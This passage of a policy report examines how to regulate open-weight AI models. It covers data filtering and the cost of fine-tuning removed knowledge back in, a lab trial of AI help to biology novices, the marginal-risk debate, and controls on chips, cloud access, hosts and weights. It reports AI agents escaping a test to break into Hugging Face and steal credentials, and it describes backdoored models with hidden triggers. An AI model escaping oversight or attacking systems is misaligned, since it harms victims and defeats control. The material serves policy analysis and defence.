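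O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to mislead anyone who asked the models about dangerous topics. This didn't reliably help, and it often raised the models' scores on those topics. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for the 10,000 steps would cost an attacker less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text. The 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the models' training data.

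O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but think the training text is the real obstacle. The fairly harmless question set and accompanying documents they used cost over $200,000 to make. They guess that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and that dangerous material would be even harder to assemble.

Restoring the filtered knowledge is hard for an amateur but much less so for a government weapons programme, which already employs the experts. It also has to be done only once, because the resulting model can be copied. If the work cost $30,000 and a thousand people used the model, that would be $30 each. Filtering probably gives the most protection when the people able to reverse it don't want to share their work, which may well be true of states.

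Research in 2026 has mostly examined whether filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases, because discarding whole documents also wastes good text. They tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in the larger ones.

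In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a step to data filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but every 50 training steps they used some of those documents to train the model to predict medical text less accurately. They then measured how much medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical research text as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with their method needed three times as much as models trained with filtering alone at about 100 million parameters, and about 20 times as much at one billion.

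That trend is encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the sizes aren't perfectly comparable. The twentyfold difference was between 0.10 million tokens and 2.09 million, and even the larger number is only about one ten-thousandth of the original training. On tests of medical questions, a longer attack erased the method's advantage over filtering out individual words.

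Biologists use specialised models trained on protein sequences to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of such models, with up to three billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved almost as much as unfiltered ones on other proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. Most of the loss was in a single viral family, the retroviruses, and filtering barely changed mutation predictions for some other families.

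Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for $47 to $79, and smaller models cost less. But these researchers already had the sequences, so they didn't face the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues rely on, which is obtaining the missing data. Filtering looks weaker when those data are in a public database.

The largest model in these filtering studies has 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately stopped training their model well before it could compete with others. A far more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed, or need less text to relearn it.

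### Biology and hacking

Filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against what O'Brien and colleagues call propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge of how a particular pathogen spreads comes from a fairly small set of documents, and a model trained without them can't easily reconstruct it. A propensity doesn't depend on precise facts, and other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

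Hacking is mostly a skill, and it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Finding a security hole requires working out what code does and where that differs from what the programmer intended, as does debugging. The biology filter could discard every document with two suspicious words and lose little that most users would miss, but a similar word list for hacking would probably remove a large part of the manuals and discussions that teach programming.

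The weakness with prompts also matters more for attacks on software, because the attacker often has the code and can show it to the model. The model can then try an attack, diagnose the failure and try again, all on the same computer. In biology, a mistake may waste weeks of laboratory work, so missing knowledge is harder to replace by trial and error.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. Even if it could, security teams might object, because they need to know how attacks work. Casper and colleagues also say that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but less well for narrow topics within one, and that OpenAI's researchers found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss. For now, the evidence supports using filters against biological weapons but gives little reason to rely on them against cyberattacks.

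### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a machine-learning journal in March 2026, list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, images and larger datasets; how training data give rise to abilities |
| Training methods | Unlearning that resists tampering; changing what a model believes without side effects; stopping a model from using dangerous information it looks up |
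| Tampering tests | Common benchmarks; which modifications to include in a worst-case estimate; how to find the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to protect the private part of a model split between user and server; how to make split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracking models | Watermarks that survive modification; working out which models descend from which; proving how a developer trained a model |

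The problems in the first three rows most directly affect whether a safeguard in the weights can hold. Better tampering tests may be the most urgent need, since researchers can't improve a defence without knowing whether it works. Casper and colleagues doubt whether any tamper resistance achieved so far is a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

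The staged-release ideas let the developer keep controlling access to the model. In a split model, for example, users download most of the layers and the developer keeps the rest on its server, so it can still refuse service. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, but researchers don't know how hard this is for large models. Another method encrypts the model so that it only accepts inputs the developer has processed, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which is thousands of times too small.

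In October 2025, Casper and colleagues reviewed ten of the most downloaded families of open language models released that year and found that developers had published very little about safeguards in the weights. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only IBM gave the subject its own section. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model, and no developer mentioned training for tamper resistance. Outsiders cannot know whether developers do more than they report.

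Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to solve these problems, because the work is risky and the benefits go mostly to others. Özcan and colleagues argue that it is much too early to give up on such safeguards, and want companies that publish weights to put as much effort into protecting them as into publishing them. That seems right as a research priority, though it leaves open what regulators should accept in the meantime.

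### What a regulator could require and check

A regulator could start by making developers disclose what they filtered, how much they removed and how they tested the result. Casper and colleagues found that developers often leave out the amount, which makes their filters hard to compare. An inspector with access to the training data could easily rerun the filter on a sample, but would have to trust that the developer trained the model only on those data.

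Cryptographers are working on proofs of training that would remove the need to trust developers. In principle, a developer could prove that it excluded certain material without revealing the rest of its data. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data currently takes far too much computation, and Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche cases. The proof also wouldn't show that the model lacks the knowledge in the excluded material, since models can sometimes piece knowledge together from harmless text.

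Regulating the result may therefore be better. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for safeguards that withstand hostile fine-tuning, but doesn't specify how much fine-tuning. A regulator could set a budget for testing this, for example $50,000, two biologists and three months. Independent testers would get the full weights and report which capabilities they restored. If they succeeded, the developer would have to keep the model closed or improve its safeguards.

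A pass would show only that this team failed to break the safeguards within this budget. Developers might also build superficial safeguards that withstand the standard attacks, as Casper and colleagues warn, so testers should keep some attacks secret. Hossain and colleagues' toolkit is a good start, because it automatically searches for each attack's most effective settings instead of letting the defence's developers choose them.

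Timing also makes data filtering harder to regulate. A developer can add refusal training in the final weeks before release, but it has to filter the data before it trains the model. If a regulator finds just before release that the filter was poor, the developer may have to either retrain the model from scratch or not publish it. A filtering rule would work better if it applied before training began, although nobody would know yet how capable the model will be.

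Developers might accept such a rule more readily if they could keep a version of the model that still has the removed ability. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights, which the developer can cut out before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the full one to trusted customers through an API. Biologists with a legitimate need would get access, but they would again depend on a company that can cut them off.

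A filtering rule, like limits on publication, helps only if misusers can't download an equally capable model from a developer the rule doesn't cover. A regulator could bar companies under its jurisdiction from hosting unfiltered models, but that would be a rule about hosting rather than filtering.

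## The case for regulating use and harm instead of models

Filtering and refusal training both aim to make the model itself safe. Some researchers think this is usually the wrong target, because the same output can be harmless or criminal depending on who uses it. A model that writes an email asking customers to update their payment details can't determine whether a bank or a fraudster will send it. The recipient's email provider and the bank that handles the payment have much more evidence of whether it is fraudulent. On this view, the law should focus on the people who misuse models, the businesses that deploy them and the sectors where harm occurs. Such rules apply whether or not the weights are public.

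Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known defenders of this view. They want most defences against misuse to be placed outside the model. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to reorganise them. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly too, giving institutions time to adapt. Their argument depends heavily on this slow pace, because courts and legislatures mostly learn from harm that has already happened, and the early harms have to be small enough to learn from.

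### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. Some of its 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. One of the paper's worked examples is sexual imagery that people create of others without their consent by altering photographs.

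The analyst first describes the threat and the people behind it, in this example individuals or online groups who target acquaintances and celebrities. Second, the analyst estimates how bad the problem would be without open models. It was already serious, since people had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Third, the analyst lists the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across several platforms.

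The analyst then asks what open models add, which in this case is a lot. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares that version, people with no technical skill can use it. A closed service could block requests for such images.

The fifth step is to consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues thought this would be hard. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so it is too late to stop them from spreading, but authorities can still pursue people who distribute the images or versions of the models made for this purpose. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions, such as that people will keep misusing models already released, however well developers protect new ones.

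Even where Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, they favoured remedies aimed at distribution and use. That is reasonable for image models that are already on people's phones, but it doesn't settle what to do about a dangerous model that nobody has published yet.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same method to automated searches for security flaws in 2024 and found a low marginal risk. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Both points need rechecking, because CrowdStrike has since reported attacks by hackers using a DeepSeek model, and Hugging Face found during an attack in July 2026 that it couldn't get the best tools to work.

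Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found gaps in six of the studies, though they added that a gap doesn't make a study wrong. Even if nobody has shown a marginal risk, the marginal risk isn't necessarily small. The word "marginal" can add to the confusion because it can also mean "small". In a reply to a reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that they mean risk compared with closed models and other technology, and that this risk may be high or low.

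### A trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are the hardest test for this view, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that a lack of written information is not what stops most would-be attackers. They also need practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and companies that make DNA to order may screen their requests. If that is right, a model that explains biology well might not help them much.

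Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this claim. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

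The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main outcome was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

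There were some signs that the models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

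The trial compared closed models with the internet, so it didn't directly measure the marginal risk of open weights. But the models ran without the usual safety classifiers, which made them somewhat like downloaded models. If the closed models still gave beginners only modest help, an open model of similar ability probably wouldn't have given much more.

That inference applies to beginners using models from mid-2025. Newer models are much more capable, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The inference also has little bearing on trained scientists, who can tell when a model is wrong and know what to ask next.

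### The American government's 2024 report

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) assessed open weights by their marginal risk when it advised President Biden. After reading 332 public comments, it concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence didn't justify restrictions but didn't rule out future ones. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The evaluation would include the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

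NTIA's *AI Model Weights* sets three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk must be greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from less capable AI and other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that people can already download.

NTIA's concern about gathering evidence this way was that researchers mostly study released models, so the evidence for withholding a model might arrive only after someone had released one with the same abilities. The government would therefore need to test models before release or forecast what they will do. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the report as saying that marginal risks would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with a perfect forecast of a model's performance.

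### Twelve small increases

NTIA's condition about existing weights also means that the baseline rises as new models add risk. Small increases then compound, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to review several releases together. If a regulator allows any model that raises the risk of some harm by up to 5% over the current level, twelve releases can raise it by 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). A ceiling fixed at 50% above the starting level would have blocked the ninth release.

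A constant 5% increase also adds more deaths with each release. If the initial risk were 1,000 expected deaths a year, the first release would add 50 and the twelfth about 86. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. For open weights in particular, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge each release against the previous one.

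Companies can increase risk by measuring themselves against competitors. A company may weaken its safeguards to match a rival's, believing that the total risk will stay the same. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that this is true only under certain conditions. For example, a model that gives bad medical advice probably does more harm as more people use it.

The LessWrong forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* gives an extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The total risk is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 89%. If one developer dropped out, it would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 86%. Each of the three could truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points to a risk that no reasonable regulator would accept. The example concerns AI that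 escapes human control, but the same arithmetic applies to several publishers of similar open-weight models.

Defenders of marginal risk have a reasonable but limited reply. If eleven models are already in circulation and nobody can recall them, withholding a twelfth prevents only the harm that the twelfth would add, so the current level of risk is the right comparison for that decision. A fixed baseline could also penalize careful developers for risks that others created. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that such a baseline could hold these developers back while competitors with weaker safeguards continue.

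The baseline can fall as well as rise, because defences improve. If each release raised the risk by 5% and defenders then cut it by 5%, it would be about 3% lower after twelve releases. If they cut it by only 2% each time, it would be about 41% higher. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step covers improvements in defences, but somebody has to check that they happen.

It seems best to report both figures. The moving baseline helps a developer decide about one model, while a fixed baseline shows whether total risk has become too high. A government would have to track total risk because no single developer is responsible for it. NTIA used marginal risk more carefully than its critics might expect, since it said that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

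### What supporters say openness provides

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method for assessing marginal risk doesn't weigh risks against benefits, or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

Some of the benefits they describe concern power more than convenience. The developer of a closed model decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for all its users, while people who have the weights can decide for themselves. Scientists who have the weights can repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has retired the model. Some research also needs a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people abuse each other online.

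These benefits have limits. Studying how a model picked up a bias may require the training data, which many open-weight developers don't publish. These developers also get less feedback for improving their models. Open weights also do little to reduce the concentration of chipmaking in a few companies.

The argument that open models help defenders gained a concrete example in July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack started with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

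Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on its own computers.

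The attacking agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* concludes that closed models caused the attack and then failed to help against it, while an open model did help. That describes this incident fairly, but it doesn't show that open models generally help defenders more than attackers. Although Hugging Face has a stake in the question, it was more cautious than the paper and said the incident was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

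A closed provider could also have solved part of the problem by approving Hugging Face's security team for access, but the team would have had to arrange this before the attack and would still have had to send the credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before they need one.

Eight days after that disclosure, Microsoft published the industry letter against prohibiting open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Microsoft and its co-signatories also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

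Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and companies with closed models would benefit from restrictions on free competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. Companies' positions can also shift quickly. The Axios article appeared on 22 July, and by early August OpenAI had signed the letter.

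### Rules that work without a gatekeeper

Criminal law applies whether or not anyone controls access to a model. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whether the hacker used a closed model, a downloaded one or none at all. The difficulty is finding the hacker. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it had a detailed log but didn't know which model was behind the attack. The attacking agents belonged to a well-known company in that case, but a criminal would try to stay hidden.

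This weakens deterrence. A hacker who expects a 2% chance of a five-year sentence faces an average penalty of about five weeks in prison. Longer sentences and catching more people both raise that figure, but catching more people is usually the better deterrent. Neither has much effect on a foreign intelligence service protected by its government, or on somebody willing to die.

Duties on businesses that deploy AI are much easier to enforce, because regulators can find and penalize those businesses. Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses begin to apply, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants will have to keep the system's logs and assign someone to oversee it. It will have the same duties if it runs an open-weight model on its own server. These duties should help prevent discrimination and careless mistakes, but fraudsters won't comply with them.

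Supporters of this approach generally want to limit developers' responsibility for other people's conduct. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner opposes making developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build", though it supports requiring transparency about serious security incidents. If the law limits liability this way, more of the burden falls on users and deployers, and victims bear the loss when neither can pay.

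Sector regulators already control many of the places where AI could do harm. Software that diagnoses disease generally needs approval as a medical device, whichever model it contains. Regulators can withdraw a product or revoke a hospital's licence without finding every copy of the weights. A duty on DNA manufacturers to screen orders would work similarly, because an attacker who runs a model privately may still have to buy DNA. Unlike most criminal penalties, screening could prevent the harm without identifying a wrongdoer. Hacking has no real equivalent of a DNA order to screen, since the attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection.

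Platform duties also partly avoid the attribution problem. Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, covered platforms must remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The platform doesn't need to know who made the image or with which model. But copies may already have spread, and Kapoor and colleagues expected some people to move to anonymous or encrypted services. A cyberattack may involve no published content to remove.

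All four kinds of rule weaken as the possible harm grows. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained why the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the person responsible can't pay for the damage or may never be sued. He also explained why rules that apply before the harm may work better in those cases.

A company with $5 million in assets might run an AI system that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year, but the company can lose at most its $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk, although the precaution would be well worth the money for everyone else. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer could insist on the precaution, but insurers also cap what they pay, and no payment could make up for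 a harm such as a pandemic.

This may be why some supporters of open weights still want a check before publication. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes offering the leading American laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Laboratories that accepted it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

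The institute admits that few models may qualify, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and still safe enough to publish. The evaluation would also cover only laboratories that had accepted the bargain. Chinese developers would not take part, and an American company could publish without an evaluation if it went without the antitrust protection.

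## The case for controlling chips, hosting and trade

Chinese laboratories can ignore an American bargain over antitrust law, but they and anyone who runs their published models still need computers. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running a large model takes electricity, specialised chips with a lot of memory and, for most people, a company that rents out both. Supporters of hardware and trade controls want to regulate these resources because they are scarcer than weights and harder to hide.

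Anthropic argues for part of this programme. In July 2026 it called for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones. It also supported open models where the risks are limited. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible. But the firm adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies, of which Anthropic is one, and won't keep sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities.

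### How much hardware an open model needs

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up about 1.05 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The weights just fit, leaving about 78 gigabytes for the conversations the model is processing.

Rounding each weight to 4 bits halves the total to 525 gigabytes, which four chips can hold. The rounding reduces accuracy, though often only slightly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and is too big for one such server even at 4 bits.

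| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.51 TB, two servers | 0.75 TB, one server | 0.38 TB, three chips |
| The example above | 1.05 trillion | 2.10 TB, two servers | 1.05 TB, one server | 0.53 TB, four chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB, five servers | 2.8 TB, three servers | 1.4 TB, two servers |

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token contain blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of these each time. A common rule of thumb is that producing a token takes about two calculations per active parameter. A model that activates 40 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters therefore needs 80 billion calculations per token instead of 2.1 trillion, or about 96% fewer. This doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts and the computer has to keep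 all of them available.

A user who is willing to wait can run the model from slower, cheaper storage. At 8 bits, the machine has to read 40 gigabytes of active parameters for every token. A solid-state drive that delivers 5 gigabytes a second would need about 8 seconds per token, or nearly an hour for a 400-token answer. Ordinary server memory that delivers 400 gigabytes a second could produce up to ten tokens a second without an AI chip. No company could serve many customers this way, but it could be enough for a patient attacker.

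### Training, serving millions and one attacker's run

An American rule of November 2026 provides a convenient threshold for comparing these uses. It applies when data centres abroad give Chinese and certain other companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that amount as 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers.

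With that many chips, a laboratory could train the model from the earlier EU example, which took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, in about four and a half months. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' top speed. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than five years. Finishing it in three months would require about 16,000 chips, which are hard to buy or rent without anyone noticing.

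Serving millions of people also takes a lot of hardware. Suppose one server can produce a total of 10,000 tokens a second for its users. A service with ten million users who each generate 20,000 tokens a day would need about 230 servers running day and night. It would also need a website and a way to take payments, which would make it easy to find.

A single attacker needs far less hardware. An attack that takes five million tokens would occupy one server for about 14 hours at just 100 tokens a second. That server is about 1% of the November threshold and draws roughly ten kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens. Hardware controls are therefore much more likely to affect who can train a model than to stop somebody from using one briefly.

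### Chip exports

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. An export licence shows officials who is selling which chips to whom and where they are going, but not what the chips will compute. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) say that verifying how a buyer inside China uses the chips is structurally very difficult. The buyer can pass them on after import, and a shell company can hide who benefits.

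Checks built into the hardware could help find smuggled chips. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its chips are in, but it doesn't let the company switch a chip off. Early versions of such checks are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. They could alert officials to a chip in Shenzhen that was licensed for Singapore, but they wouldn't show how the chip is being used.

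American policy has also wavered. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this could let Chinese buyers buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. A million chips would fill 125,000 servers, each of which could run the 1.05-trillion-parameter model.

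The case for chip controls is stronger when the aim is to slow the next model. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributes China's weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud services and lagging models to its weakness in chipmaking equipment. But it found that China buys many advanced chips lawfully and gets around the export controls by renting. Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to be an example. Citing a White House statement, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

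If that is right, a working control on rented chips might have delayed Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. It could do nothing about the model now that the weights are public. It also wouldn't affect an American criminal, who can buy a server in the United States without exporting anything.

### Cloud customer checks

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, even one server for an afternoon. The companies would have had a name and payment details on file for each foreign customer, though a customer could have defeated the check with a false identity or a willing intermediary.

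The proposal doesn't seem to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a separate order from his first term, but Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that cloud services still had no dedicated system of controls.

The November 2026 rule instead requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre gives certain companies more computing power than the threshold. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Russia, Iran or another place under an American arms embargo. The exporter is expected to collect the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data centre won't or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, unless the exporter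 resolves the doubt before going ahead.

Data centres that already serve these companies on a large scale would have 90 days to get a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As of 18 November, the rule had not taken effect because it had not yet appeared in the Federal Register.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it hasn't become law.

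The rule has gaps even if it survives in court. National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since nobody has exported their chips. A customer could also divide a large job among many small rentals. The rule counts linked data centres together, but only once someone discovers that they are linked.

Members of Tang and Tran's working group pointed out that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower. That would lower the November rule's threshold to nine or ten servers. Cloud companies would have to compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts, and many of the customers under scrutiny would be academics and start-ups. Detecting a job run on a single server would mean checking almost everyone who rents AI chips.

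Cloud companies have an advantage over chip sellers because they meter usage for billing and can cut a customer off. But if a customer rents a whole server, the company can see only that the machine is busy, and that looks much the same whether the customer is summarising contracts or planning a break-in.

### Duties on hosts and repositories

A company that hosts the model itself can see much more, because requests and answers pass through its software. The law could require it to identify customers who want help with sensitive work, filter dangerous requests and investigate suspicious accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on the government to abandon export controls that don't work, and argues that policymakers should recognise that firms providing access to models are often well placed to do this.

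Duties on hosts could cover a lot of use. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In the earlier formula, these duties would lower s, the share of misusers who can switch to a model without a gate, but not to zero, because a determined misuser can choose a host in another country or rent a bare server.

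In September 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If the liability were broad, American hosts would probably drop the models, and their customers could move to foreign hosts, where no American company would see the requests. A duty that hosts can meet by screening and monitoring seems better than broad liability for preventing misuse, because it gives customers less reason to leave. However, it does less to reduce dependence on China.

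Repositories such as Hugging Face can count downloads and scan the files people upload. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had found over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, War on the Rocks reports. Such scans protect users from tampered files, but they don't show whether a model could help design a pathogen or who will try to use it for that.

Requiring repositories to take down copies advertised as lacking refusals would be practical and would make them harder for casual users to find. People could still distribute them by file-sharing, as they did with LLaMA. A repository could also check the identity of everyone who downloads a powerful model, but it could not control what approved users then did with the file. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would require such checks and destroy "the core of open access", while doing little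 about domestic misuse.

### Bans on business use

Governments could also ban companies from using models that no regulator has approved. Inspectors could look at contracts, invoices and lists of installed software, and employees could report violations. This would work best in sectors where inspections are already routine, such as banking and healthcare.

Deciding which models the ban covers would be harder. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to a company running one on its own servers, to a model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Casper and colleagues list working out which models descend from which as an open technical problem, so a company might not know that its supplier's model is a modified Qwen.

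An approval requirement would mostly burden honest businesses, because criminals would not apply. In July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter that cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network. Nearly half of those founders used open-weight models in their products.

Approval rules can still be worthwhile for protecting the organizations that use a model and their customers, which is a different aim from preventing outsiders from misusing the same weights. War on the Rocks describes models with hidden flaws that only a very specific input activates. Such a model passes leading safety tests and later fails when an attacker chooses. An electricity company has good reason to want an independent check before relying on a model that might have such a flaw.

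### Export controls on the weights themselves

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of both chips and weights. It created an export-control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold was roughly twice what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule required a licence to send such weights to any other country, but exempted companies from 18 close partners of the United States if they stored the weights securely.

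Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The second exemption made sense because there is little point in stopping foreigners from buying something weaker than what they can download. But each stronger open release also loosened the control on closed models, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American weights from control by publishing better ones.

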